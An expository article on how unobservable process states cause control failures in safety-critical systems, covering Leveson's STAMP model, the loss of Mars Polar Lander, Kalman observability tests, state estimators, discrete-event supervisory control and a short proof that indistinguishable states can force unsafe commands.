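# Unobservable process states as a cause of control failures in safety-critical systems

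## Safety as a control problem

A safety-critical system is one that can kill people, destroy property or pollute the environment if it behaves incorrectly. Examples include airliners, chemical plants and radiotherapy machines. The controller of such a system may be a pilot, a computer program or a whole company, and it can act only on what it believes about the system (for a program, the values it has stored). Sometimes the controller receives the same information whether the system is safe or in danger, so it may give a command that suits one state and does harm in the other, even though every part is working. Engineers call a system's state unobservable when the controller cannot work it out from the information it has.

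Much of the work on such accidents goes back to Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) treats safety as a control problem and presents an accident model based on that idea, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She developed STAMP as an alternative to an older view of accidents that still underlies most safety analysis.

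### From chains of failures to safety constraints

In the older model, an accident is a chain of failures, each causing the next. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate this in *STPA Handbook* with a tank explosion. Moisture gets into the tank and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal gives way under the operating pressure, and flying fragments injure people or damage equipment. The remedy is to break the chain, for example with thicker metal or a barrier between the tank and the people near it. Analysts can also estimate the probability of each link and combine the estimates into a probability for the whole chain.

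Analyzing a system part by part works if the parts behave the same way together as they do separately, and if they fail at random. Leveson and Thomas grant that both assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical equipment. The assumptions hold much less well for software and people. In one of their examples, a Navy pilot following a test plan aimed at the aircraft ahead of him and fired a dummy missile. The software had a rule, unknown to those involved, for substituting a different missile when the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile instead, even though nothing on the aircraft had broken.

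A chain of events also has no natural beginning, so whoever writes the accident report decides how far back to trace it. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* describes the case of American fighters that shot down American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The official chain of events includes the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the radio frequency required in the zone, which makes them look partly to blame. An independent account adds that their commander had exempted helicopters from that rule to reduce a different danger.

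STAMP starts from the conditions a system must maintain to keep people from getting hurt. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. For example, two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation are in a hazardous state even if they miss each other. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. On this view, an accident happens because the system did not enforce its safety constraints, and investigators must find out why. Component failures still matter, but investigators must also explain why they happened and why nothing contained the damage. In a more recent paper, *Safety-III*, Leveson says there is no such thing as a root cause.

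A system can therefore be reliable without being safe. In an example from the same paper, a gun that fires every time somebody pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but it is safe to fire only in the desert.

Leveson uses "control" to cover physical barriers, maintenance procedures, laws, insurance and a company's habits, as well as computers and operators. With so broad a definition, almost any accident can be described afterwards as a failure of control, so no single accident could count against STAMP. Leveson and Thomas describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents occur. The fair test of such assumptions is whether they help people find causes they would otherwise have missed.

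### The control loop and its four conditions

The basic unit of STAMP is the feedback loop, and a thermostat is one of the simplest examples. The room is the controlled process, and its temperature is the relevant process state. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to the controller as feedback. The controller stores the reading in its process model, which holds the present state of the room and a rule for how heating changes it. A control algorithm compares the stored temperature with the occupant's setpoint, and if the room is too cold, the controller issues a control action, "heat on". An actuator, here a switch, carries out the command. The room warms up, and when the sensor reading reaches the setpoint, the controller turns the heating off. Disturbances such as an open window also change the temperature.

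Every stage takes time. The switch may respond late, the room warms slowly, and the sensor may take readings only at intervals, so the process model always describes the room as it was a little earlier. A good controller has to allow for delays that it cannot measure directly.

Leveson uses four conditions that anyone or anything must meet to control a process. They come from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things).

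| Condition | Place in the loop | In a thermostat | How accidents follow when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: the controller has something to maintain | The setpoint or safety constraint given to the controller | The chosen temperature | Nobody has identified the hazard, or nobody has given the controller the constraint |
| Action: the controller can affect the process | The path down from controller to process, through actuators | The switch and the heater | Commands have too little effect, or several controllers work against each other |
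| Model: the controller has, or is, a model of the process | Inside the controller | The stored temperature and the rule about heating | The model no longer matches the process |
| Observability: the controller can ascertain the process state | The path up from process to controller, through sensors | The thermometer | Feedback is missing or inadequate, so the controller cannot correct its model |

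The model and observability conditions are easy to confuse, because bad feedback usually causes harm by making the controller's model wrong. If the thermometer hangs in direct sunlight, it may read 20 degrees in both a warm room and a freezing one, and the heating stays off in both. A better control algorithm will not help as long as that reading is its only input. But a model can also be wrong when the sensors are fine, because somebody built it on a false assumption or because the process has changed since. Control theory defines observability more strictly, as whether the controller could recover the state from the whole record of feedback and commands.

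Some protections work without observing the process state. Leveson describes a high-power electrical outlet behind a door, with the circuit running through the door. Opening the door breaks the circuit, so nothing has to detect that it is open. She calls this a passive control. An active control would need a sensor on the door and a controller to interpret the signal and cut the power in time. Active controls are often preferable because they are more flexible, weigh less and work over long distances, but each one requires engineers to make the process state visible to a controller.

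### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

When the process model and the process disagree, the result is often an unsafe control action, a command that leads to a hazard in a given context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and illustrate them with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires: the brakes stay off as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing.
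- It gives a command that creates a hazard: the brakes come on during a normal takeoff.
- It gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order: the brakes come on too long after touchdown.
- It stops the command too soon or applies it for too long: the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

None of these descriptions makes sense without its context. Braking is right after landing but dangerous on takeoff, and no engineer would have built in a command that was dangerous in every context. Leveson and Thomas also insist that the context should describe actual conditions. "The brakes come on during a normal takeoff" is a proper description, but "the brakes come on when the controller wrongly believes that the aircraft is landing" mixes the unsafe command with one possible cause. In STPA, the hazard analysis method they base on STAMP, analysts look for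 causes, including mistaken process models, after identifying the unsafe commands.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Radio contact ended on schedule shortly before the craft entered the atmosphere and never resumed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme for NASA, appointed a board to find out why.

The Mars Polar Lander was to descend on a parachute and then on engines, which had to stop as soon as it touched down. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs was meant to detect contact with the ground. According to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), ground tests showed that these sensors could also produce a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the craft still hung from its parachute. The software accepted a signal as a touchdown if it lasted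 for two consecutive readings, and most of the false signals in the tests did. The designers meant the software to ignore any signal that came before it began checking for touchdown, at an altitude of 40 metres, but it kept the early signal in memory. At 40 metres it would have found a touchdown already recorded and shut down the engines. The lander, then falling at about 13 metres per second, would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

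This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board listed other plausible causes, including a steep landing site, a damaged heatshield and a loss of balance as propellant shifted between the tanks. It nonetheless had "little doubt" about the probable cause, and considered it almost certain that at least one of the three sensors had given a false signal that the software accepted.

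In terms of the four conditions, the goal was sound, since the engines were there to limit the speed of impact, and nothing in the reconstruction requires a fault in the engines themselves. The failure was in the process model, which held "landed" while the craft was still in the air. Shutting down the engines is correct on the ground but fatal at 40 metres, and the command depended on a single stored value that was the same in both cases. The shutdown logic did not use information available on board that would have distinguished the two states. The spacecraft carried a radar altimeter, and a fresh reading of the leg sensors at 40 metres should have shown no contact.

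Whether any component failed depends on the standard used. Leveson and Thomas present the loss as an accident without a component failure, since the sensors behaved as expected and the software requirements did not mention the false signals. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) supports their second point. Engineers knew that the sensors produced such signals, but neither the requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the software could withstand them. The review board was harsher, writing that the software "was not properly implemented". The board judged the program by what the designers intended, while Leveson and Thomas judged it by the written requirements. On either account nothing broke, and a more reliable sensor of the same design would have sent the same false signal.

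### Managers and regulators as controllers

The software was only the lowest-level controller. In STAMP, a control structure is a diagram of all the controllers in a system, arranged in levels. In commercial aviation, air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the brakes and control surfaces. The crew controls the automation and is also part of air traffic control's controlled process. The airline's managers, the regulator and the legislature are at higher levels. Laws, standards, budgets and procedures are control actions passed down the structure, while incident reports, audits and test results are passed up as feedback. Because a downward arrow does not guarantee that an instruction is followed, analysts have to consider what happens when it gets lost or the people below ignore it.

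Each of these controllers needs its own process model. In Leveson's example, an oil refinery's manager has to know how well the staff maintain the safety equipment, what training they have had and how closely they follow the safety rules. The oil company's chief executive needs a less detailed model that covers every refinery. Delays are longer at higher levels of control. A standard, for example, can take years to write, and the technology may have changed by then.

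Mars Polar Lander had the same problem at this level. After NASA lost its companion craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL had more than fifty senior experts analyze how the landing could fail. They considered a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, but they judged the software from a description of its design and testing supplied by the main contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics. That description was consistent with working software and raised no concerns. The JPL Special Review Board also found that JPL, under pressure to cut costs, had kept its own project team small, which left its line managers with essentially no visibility into the work.

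Another loss from the same year involved developers' mistaken beliefs about their own testing. In April 1999 a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage left a Milstar military communications satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 into a file that the flight software used. Several organisations helped check that software, but according to Leveson, each thought another was testing it with the actual file, and nobody was.

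In *Safety management*, Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), who write from experience in the nuclear industry, call "control" a metaphor, though a useful one, when the controlled process is a company. They argue that successful control needs a model of the system, observability, controllability (the power to move the system from one state to another) and a preference relation, which separates desired from undesired outcomes. This list is nearly the same as Leveson's, with controllability and the preference relation corresponding to her action and goal conditions. Both lists come from control theory, so their agreement is not independent proof that organisations work this way.

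Wahlström and Rollenhagen also claim less for the four conditions. They consider the conditions necessary, but say that meeting them does not prove a whole plant safe, because an unknown sequence of events could always lead to an accident. They divide a system's possible states into a safe region, an unsafe region and a region whose safety is unknown, and note that a manager choosing among outcomes has to weigh safety against other aims.

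## What makes a process state unobservable

Before building a system, engineers can use control theory to test on paper whether it meets Ashby's observability condition. The test goes back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who wanted to know what kind of information a controller needs and how much.

Kalman (1960), in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers needed at one moment to predict what the system will do next, given the commands it will receive. He called directly measurable quantities "outputs", and one of his examples was a car's speed, read from the speedometer. A system is observable if a finite record of its outputs, together with the commands over the same period, determines its starting state. The controller can then calculate the present state. Equivalently, as the engineering association IEEE puts it, any two different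 starting states must produce outputs that differ at some point.

The definition refers to a record because one reading is rarely enough to determine the state. A single photograph of a vehicle shows its position but not its speed, which can be calculated by comparing it with a second photograph taken one second later.

### A vehicle with one sensor

Take a rail vehicle on a straight track that ends at a buffer. Its state consists of its position p and its velocity v, and the controller's command u sets its acceleration. Writing a prime for "rate of change of", the model is:

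p′ = v  
v′ = u

Engineers write a linear system as x′ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx, where x lists the state variables, u the commands, and y the outputs. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the commands affect it, and C what the sensors measure.

Kalman's test counts the independent facts about the state that the record contains. The output gives Cx. After the controller subtracts the known effect of its own commands, the output's first derivative gives CAx and its second gives CA²x. In a system with n state variables, terms after CAⁿ⁻¹x add no new information. Stacking the rows of C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix, whose rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The system is observable if and only if the rank is n, a standard theorem covered in Lehigh University's *State Space Control*. The vehicle has two state variables, so its matrix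 needs rank 2.

| Sensor measures | C | CA | Rank | What the record fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | Position and velocity |
| Velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | Velocity only |

A position sensor measures position p, and the rate of change of its readings gives velocity v. A speedometer measures v, but the rate of change of its readings gives only the acceleration that the controller commanded, so neither reveals position. Two vehicles 400 metres apart that start at the same speed and obey the same commands will always produce the same speedometer record. If one has 500 metres of track left and the other has 100, full speed may be fine for the first but disastrous for the second.

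The controller could add up its speed readings to get the distance travelled, but it would also need the starting point to know the vehicle's position, and the record does not supply it. Driving the vehicle about does not help, because the commands play no role in the observability of a linear system (Taha, 2017, *Observability and State Estimator Design of Dynamical LTI Systems*).

Kalman (1963) showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable. An engineer who models a process only by giving commands and recording the responses can therefore produce a model that matches every test but omits a hidden part of the process.

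### When ignorance fades by itself

Some hidden quantities do no lasting harm, because errors in estimating them shrink over time. Suppose the vehicle's state also included the temperature of its brakes, with no sensor to measure it. Brakes cool towards the temperature of the air, so a controller that models their heating and cooling will end up close to the true temperature even if its first guess is off by 100 degrees.

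Engineers call a system detectable if everything that its outputs fail to reveal dies away. In *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, Darouach (2026) expresses this as a requirement that, with no commands acting, the state must tend to zero if the outputs read zero forever. The vehicle with only a speedometer fails this test. If it is parked 100 metres from the zero mark on the track, its speedometer reads zero forever while its position stays at 100 metres.

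Detectability is a weaker condition than observability, and it does not limit how long an estimate takes to become accurate. If the brakes take half an hour to cool, the controller's estimate of their temperature may be badly wrong for much of that time, and the controller may have to brake in the meantime.

### Estimating what no sensor measures

When a sensor measures position, the controller can obtain the velocity by running a copy of the model alongside the vehicle. Whenever the copy predicts a different reading from the one that arrives, the controller corrects the copy. This arrangement is a state estimator, or, in control theory, an observer. Writing p̂ and v̂ for the estimates and y for the position reading, one such estimator is:

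p̂′ = v̂ + 3(y − p̂)  
v̂′ = u + 2(y − p̂)

The numbers 3 and 2 are its gains, which set how strongly it reacts to a discrepancy. Subtracting these equations from the vehicle's own gives the behaviour of the errors, E = p − p̂ in position and F = v − v̂ in velocity:

E′ = −3E + F  
F′ = −2E

The command u has cancelled out, so accelerating the vehicle adds no error to the estimate. The solutions depend on the roots of λ² + 3λ + 2 = 0, called the poles of the error, which are −1 and −2. Because both are negative, each error is a sum of two terms that shrink with time in proportion to exp(−t) and exp(−2t).

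If the estimator starts with the right position but an estimated velocity of zero when the vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, then E = 10exp(−t) − 10exp(−2t) and F = 20exp(−t) − 10exp(−2t).

| Time (seconds) | Position error (metres) | Velocity error (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 2.52 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The position error grows at first, because the copy stays behind while the vehicle moves away. The estimator detects its velocity error from this growing discrepancy. Without the correction terms, the velocity error would stay at 10 metres per second and the position error would grow by 10 metres every second. In *Linear State Feedback*, Lemos rejects an uncorrected copy because it does not reduce the effect of disturbances and uncertainty.

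If the vehicle has only a speedometer, no choice of gains can correct the position error. The correction depends only on the velocity error, so one pole stays at zero. Taha states the general rule that no gain can make the estimator track the state if the unobservable part of a system is unstable.

Sensor readings contain noise, and no model is exact. A one-metre error in the position reading pushes the velocity estimate away from the true value by 2 metres per second for every second the error lasts. Moving the poles to −10 and −20 makes the estimate converge faster, but it requires gains of 30 and 200, so the same error pushes the velocity estimate away a hundred times as fast.

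Low gains make the estimate more sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose the model leaves out a slope that slows the vehicle by 0.5 metres per second every second. With gains of 3 and 2, the estimated velocity settles at 0.75 metres per second above the true one, compared with 0.075 for gains of 30 and 200. The designer has to decide whether to trust the model or the sensor more, depending on which is worse. Gopinath (2026), who worked on the theory of these estimators as a doctoral student, writes in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that the designer can choose how the estimation error behaves on paper, but that noise, model error, numerical conditioning and bandwidth limit any physical estimator.

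The rank test ignores noise, so a system can pass it and still be unobservable in practice. If a speedometer read 0.0001 metres per second too high for every metre along the track, position would affect the reading and the rank would rise to 2. But the readings of the two vehicles 400 metres apart would differ by only 0.04 metres per second, which ordinary sensor noise could easily hide.

The test also assumes that the controller knows every input. Wind, faults and other controllers can add unknown inputs, and Darouach studies when the state can be recovered despite them. One example has three state variables, two outputs and an unknown input that also disturbs one of the measurements. All three variables can be nonzero while both outputs stay at zero, although here the variables decay toward zero.

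### States that change in steps

A discrete state, such as whether a valve is open or which mode an autopilot is in, may have no rate of change for the controller to use. The controller infers the state from the outputs it receives and the events it knows about, such as a button press or an automatic mode change.

Oishi, Hwang and Tomlin (2003) distinguish two degrees of observability in *Immediate Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Application to User-Interface Design*. A system is eventually observable if some finite sequence of events and outputs, however long, reveals both its starting state and its present state. It is immediately observable if the present output, together with either the last or the next event, is enough to determine the present state. They hold that interfaces to safety-critical systems need immediate observability.

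The example has four states, two events (a and b) and two outputs (A and B). States 2 and 3 produce output A, and states 1 and 4 produce output B. Event a can lead to states 1, 2 or 4, and event b can lead to states 1 or 3. To find the present state, the controller takes the states the last event can lead to and keeps those that produce the present output.

| Last event | Present output | Possible present states |
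|---|---|---|
| a | A | 2 |
| b | A | 3 |
| b | B | 1 |
| a | B | 1 or 4 |

After event a and output B, states 1 and 4 are indistinguishable. Oishi and colleagues follow two runs that each begin with output B and produce B again after event a. The controller cannot yet determine the system's initial or current state. Next, event b occurs in the first run and event a in the second, and both outputs change to A. The controller can now determine that the first run has reached state 3 and the second state 2, and can work out the earlier states. So the system is eventually observable but not immediately observable.

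The difference can be decisive for safety. Suppose a certain command is harmless in state 1 and dangerous in state 4. A controller that has to decide whether to issue it just after event a and output B cannot rely on the next event to identify the state, because that event may be the command itself. A simple change would solve the problem in this example. If state 4 alone produced a third output, the last event and the present output would always be enough to identify the state.

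Software has many unobservable states. Dix (1991), in *Formal Methods for Interactive Systems*, calls a display ambiguous if two different command histories can produce it and the same further commands could then give different results. For example, a pocket calculator shows 4 after somebody types either 3 + 4 or just 4, but pressing "=" gives 7 in the first case and 4 in the second.

Unlike the driver of the vehicle with only a speedometer, a calculator's user can find out more by giving commands. Dix calls a plan for doing this a strategy. One example is scrolling through a document to see the parts that are off the screen. But a command that reveals part of the state can also change the state. In Dix's model of a calculator with a memory, recalling the stored number erases the running total. Dix also proves that for one simple editor, whose undo command can go back any number of steps,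 no strategy that finishes can reveal everything that later commands depend on. Pressing a key to see what happens is reasonable on a calculator but may be unacceptable in a chemical plant.

### Other ways of not knowing

A controller can be wrong about the process state for reasons that call for different remedies, but people often describe them all as "the operator couldn't see it".

The state may be **unmeasured but inferable**, like the velocity of a vehicle with a position sensor. The controller then needs a better estimator, but not necessarily a new sensor. In a variant of this problem, the information exists in the system but does not reach the controller that needs it. Gopinath recalls test pilots who disliked an autopilot because it had cut the mechanical connection between the joystick and the aircraft's control surfaces. The automatic control was precise, but the pilots could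 no longer feel the aircraft's behavior through the forces on the joystick. Gopinath proposed moving the joystick according to an estimate of the aircraft's state. Similarly, the shutdown logic of Mars Polar Lander made no use of the onboard altimeter. Observability therefore depends both on the process and on which feedback a particular controller receives and uses.

The state may be **measured wrongly**. Suppose the position sensor always reads 50 metres too high. The estimator will settle on a position 50 metres too high and a correct velocity. Its predictions will then match the readings perfectly, so comparing the two will not reveal the fault. If the unknown offset is added as a third state variable, the observability matrix needs rank 3 but still has rank 2, so the offset is itself unobservable. Adding a second position sensor known to have no offset raises the rank to 3. If either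 sensor may have an offset, the controller can detect that they disagree but cannot determine which one is wrong. An attacker who controls a sensor can deliberately choose its error.

Information may also be correct but **late**. At 20 metres per second, a position reading that is half a second old is 10 metres behind the vehicle's actual position. If the delay is known, the controller can use its model to update the estimate, but it will miss any disturbance that began within the last half second. In discrete systems the delay can be much longer. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) describes research on fault diagnosis, in which the fault is an unobservable event and the task is to infer from later observations whether and when it happened. Such a diagnosis protects people only if it comes before the controller has to act.

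Finally, a display may show the state to an operator who does not notice it. A rank test will not detect this problem, because the state is still mathematically observable. Oishi and colleagues warn that too much information can overwhelm users, while too little can confuse and mislead them. If an operator overlooks one indicator among two hundred others, the effect on their process model may be the same as if it were missing, but adding a sensor and its indicator could make the problem worse.

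### Telling apart the states that matter

Tasks often do not require full observability. If the rail vehicle's controller only has to keep to a speed limit, a speedometer is enough, even though the position is unobservable. If it has to stop the vehicle before the buffer, it also needs a way to determine the position, which the speedometer alone does not provide.

Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022) use a version of Kalman's test for such cases in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*. The rows of a matrix F pick out the quantities the controller needs. The system is functionally observable if adding these rows to the observability matrix leaves its rank unchanged, which means that those quantities can be computed from the record. For the speed limit, F is (0, 1), which is already a row of the speedometer's matrix, so the rank stays at 1. For the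 buffer, F is (1, 0), and adding it raises the rank from 1 to 2.

The same reasoning applies when two vehicles share a track and a radar measures only the distance between them. Their state has four variables, two positions and two velocities, but the observability matrix has rank 2, so the controller cannot determine where on the track either vehicle is. It can still determine the gap and how fast it is closing, which may be enough to enforce a minimum separation.

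For large networks such as power grids, Montanari and colleagues replace the calculation with a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it influences. When each variable of interest also influences its own rate of change, the main requirement is that a path of arrows leads from it to some sensor. One of their examples has ten variables, but its observability matrix has rank 9 because one variable has no path to a sensor. An estimator can still recover the variable they want to know, because that variable does have a path. Their condition concerns the pattern of connections and holds for all but exceptional values of the numbers in the model. It does not measure how well a particular estimator handles noise.

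Nonlinear systems need a definition of functional observability that does not use rank conditions. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) defines it as distinguishability, meaning that two different values of the quantity of interest can never correspond to the same output record.

For discrete systems, the corresponding idea concerns the controller's decisions. In supervisory control theory, the controller, called a supervisor, watches the events a process produces and blocks some of them to keep the process within permitted behaviour. It cannot see or block every event. *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) establishes when a supervisor can keep the process within permitted behaviour despite both limits.

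The observability condition compares histories, meaning the sequences of events that have occurred so far. Two permitted histories look the same to the supervisor if they differ only in events it cannot observe. Any event that the process could produce after either history must then be permitted after both or after neither. The supervisor therefore does not need to know the exact state, as long as the histories it cannot distinguish allow the same control decision.

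In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham state that a supervisor that produces exactly the permitted behaviour exists if and only if the behaviour meets this observability condition and is also controllable, meaning that it never requires the supervisor to block an event it cannot block. A computer can check the observability condition fairly quickly. Building a supervisor is harder, because a controller that cannot determine the process's state must consider every state the process might be in. Wonham and colleagues add that there may be no single least restrictive solution, so a designer may have to choose among several safe compromises.

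Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the theory with two vehicles that travel along a one-way track from station A to station B. The track has four sections, and the vehicles must never be in the same section at once. Detectors register most movements, but not a move from section 1 to section 2. After the first vehicle sets off, the supervisor therefore cannot tell which of these two sections it is in. Letting the second vehicle leave would be harmless if the first were in section 2, but could cause a collision if the first were still in section 1.

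The supervisor they calculate is even more restrictive, holding the second vehicle at station A until the leader has reached section 4. A light before section 2 could stop the second vehicle further along, but their method cannot use it because it requires normality, a stricter condition than Lin and Wonham's, under which a supervisor may not block a move it cannot observe. Section 3 has no light at its entrance, so a vehicle that has left the station could run into the leader there. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) later introduced a less restrictive condition that allows a supervisor to block unobservable moves, and in the paper's own guideway example it permits more behaviour than normality does. Under either condition, the missing detector causes delays but need not cause a collision, because keeping the second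 vehicle at the station is safe wherever the leader is.

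## When an unobservable state makes an unsafe action unavoidable

Unlike the supervisor in the guideway example, some controllers have no command that is safe whatever the hidden state is. The argument that they must then act unsafely in at least one state has four premises:

1. The controller chooses its commands according to its process model.
2. Feedback keeps the process model in line with the process.
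3. Two possible process states give the controller the same feedback.
4. No available command is safe in both states.

Whatever the controller does would therefore be unsafe in one of the two states. This includes doing nothing, since withholding a command can also be an unsafe control action.

### The proof

Suppose a process can be in either of two states, and the controller's record of everything it has received and done so far is the same in both. A deterministic controller chooses its command from this record alone, so it gives the same command in either state. If no command is safe in both states, the controller's command is unsafe in at least one of them.

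The proof uses only the last two premises, so it holds whether the controller has an excellent process model, a poor one or none at all. The first two premises explain how the harm usually comes about, through a wrong process model. The proof does not show that an accident will happen, because the process may never enter the dangerous state, or the controller may guess correctly every time.

In a closely related result from computer science, *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) shows that if a fact is a necessary condition for an action, then knowing that fact is also necessary. An agent "knows" a fact, in this sense, if the fact holds in every possible situation that looks the same to the agent. Suppose a bank requires its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough money, and a machine pays Alice without knowing that she has enough. Then there is a possible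 situation that looks the same to the machine but in which she has too little. The machine would pay her in that situation too, breaking the rule.

Knowledge of this kind depends on which situations can occur. In an example from Moses, someone who sees that a lamp's switch is on can conclude that the lamp is lit only if bulbs never burn out. A designer who forgets that bulbs can burn out will therefore wrongly think that two states are distinguishable.

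With more than two possible states, comparing them in pairs is not enough, because every pair can share a safe command even when no command is safe in all of them. Suppose the only safe commands are a and b in the first of three states, b and c in the second, and a and c in the third. Each command is then unsafe in one of the states.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that no command is safe in both states. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can observe its surroundings but does not know which of several environments it is in. If the near-optimal actions for two environments overlap, one action may work in both, and the agent may not need to tell the environments apart. If no action is near-optimal in both, and there is a clear gap in value between near-optimal actions and the rest, an agent that does well in both environments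 must have different memory contents in each. The paper's bound implies that if the agent faces the choice at its first step with the same memory in both environments, it loses at least half of that gap in one of them.

### A tank and an aircraft

Suppose a tank has a safe limit of 10 metres, but its gauge goes up only to 9. The gauge shows 9 whether the level is normal at 9.5 metres or overfull at 10.5. Real tanks have overflowed while their gauges showed nothing alarming. The controller can keep filling the tank or stop, and stopping is safe in both states.

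The only difficulty is the cost of stopping for nothing. Let a needless stop cost 1 and an overflow 10,000, and assume that stopping an overfull tank prevents the overflow at no further cost. If p is the probability that the tank is overfull, continuing costs 10,000p on average and stopping costs 1 − p. Stopping is better when

10,000p > 1 − p, or p > 1/10,001.

The threshold is about 1 in 10,000, so a controller that is 99.9 per cent sure the tank is normal should still stop. At that confidence, 999 of every 1,000 stops would be needless, and an operator who judged the rule by how often a stop was necessary would probably want to abandon it.

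The threshold depends on the costs, and would fall to about one in a million if an overflow cost a million times as much as an unnecessary stop. Few plants have enough experience to estimate such small probabilities, so a controller that can stop cheaply and safely should do so whenever the reading is ambiguous, unless there is strong evidence that the tank is normal.

Pilots can face a harder choice when the airspeed indicators fail. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, which is more likely at low speed. The pilot then has to lower the nose. Flying too fast may structurally damage the aircraft or make it hard to control, so the pilot has to reduce thrust and may gently raise the nose. Without airspeed readings, the crew may feel only that the airframe is shaking, which can happen near either limit. Lowering the nose near the maximum speed increases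 the speed further, while raising it near a stall makes the stall more likely.

If either mistake causes a loss of 10,000, the crew's best option is to act on the more probable state. The table compares the average loss from the best available command in the two cases.

| Probability that the tank is overfull, or the aircraft near a stall | Best command for the tank | Average loss | Best command for the aircraft | Average loss |
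|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Keep feeding | 0.1 | Slow down | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Stop | 0.999 | Slow down | 10 |
| 1 in 2 | Stop | 0.5 | Either | 5,000 |

When the two possible states are equally likely, the tank's controller and the crew face the same uncertainty, but the crew's expected loss is 10,000 times as high. The tank's controller can always avoid disaster by accepting a loss of about 1.

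In the aircraft example, the crew may still have a safe action even if they do not know whether they are flying too slow or too fast. Airlines train pilots to set a memorised combination of pitch (the angle of the nose) and thrust when they cannot trust the airspeed reading. A suitable combination brings the aircraft towards a safe speed from either state. However, it takes time to work, and an aircraft that has already stalled needs its nose lowered first. The two states therefore require incompatible commands only when the aircraft is so close to a limit that a gradual correction would come too late.

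### Ways out and what they cost

A controller with memory can often distinguish states that give the same current reading. The proof therefore compares whole records, and one more event can reveal the state of a system such as the four-state example of Oishi and colleagues. The tank's operator could note when the gauge reached 9 metres and, if the feed raises the level by half a metre an hour, calculate that the tank will reach its limit two hours later. A state estimator makes the same kind of calculation continuously.

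But errors build up in such a calculation. If the level actually rises by 0.6 metres an hour, the tank passes its limit after an hour and forty minutes, twenty minutes before the operator expects. The record can also get lost when a computer restarts or shifts change. Sometimes the remembered information itself causes the failure, as it probably did on Mars Polar Lander, where the software kept a false touchdown signal from earlier in the descent.

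Instead of waiting for more information, the controller may be able to probe the process by giving a command and observing the response. A useful probe must be safe in both states and produce different feedback in each before the controller has to act. If no command is safe in both states, no such probe exists. An aircraft crew that cannot tell whether it is near a stall or an overspeed cannot pitch the nose up and then down to see which helps. The tank's operator, however, can safely pause the feed and check the level with a dipstick.

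A perfect check would be worth at most about 1 for the tank, because the controller can always stop with a loss of about 1. It would be worth up to 5,000 for the aircraft, where probing is also harder to do safely.

A safe default removes the need to find out the true state, but using it leaves someone worse off. In Moses's example, a cash machine that has lost its connection to the bank keeps the bank's rule by refusing to pay Alice, even though she has plenty of money. Other systems have no safe default. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and switching off a pump is dangerous if it supplies cooling water.

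Some defaults also require the controller to force an event. Supervisors in classical supervisory control theory can only block events, but an emergency shutdown has to force a halt before the process does anything else. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, study supervisors that can force events but cannot observe all of them. Such a supervisor must make the same forcing decision after any two histories it cannot tell apart.

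In one example, the supervisor cannot distinguish between three histories, and a forbidden event could follow one of them. Forcing a particular permitted event prevents the forbidden one, but it also rules out another permitted event after a second history. Allowing the supervisor to force either of two events restores the lost event but rules out a different permitted event after the third history. The supervisor can keep the process safe, but only by also preventing some permitted event.

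Engineers can avoid the dilemma by changing the system. An overflow pipe at 10 metres, leading to a second vessel, keeps the tank from becoming overfull whatever the controller does, though it costs money and the second vessel can fill up too. An independent switch at 10 metres would not prevent overfilling but would make it detectable, as long as somebody tests and maintains the switch. An aircraft can fly lower, where the gap between its stalling speed and its maximum speed is wider, but it will usually burn more fuel.

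Sometimes changing the rule for sending messages is enough to remove the uncertainty. Moses describes four agents in a line, each with a number, where the first must print the largest number and nothing else. The first agent has 75 and receives "100" from the second. If the message gives only the second agent's own number, the third may have 150, and printing 100 would be a mistake. But if each agent, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, the first agent can tell from the same message that 100 is the largest. Similarly, a report of "no alarm" in a plant is more informative if the sender has to check every tank first.

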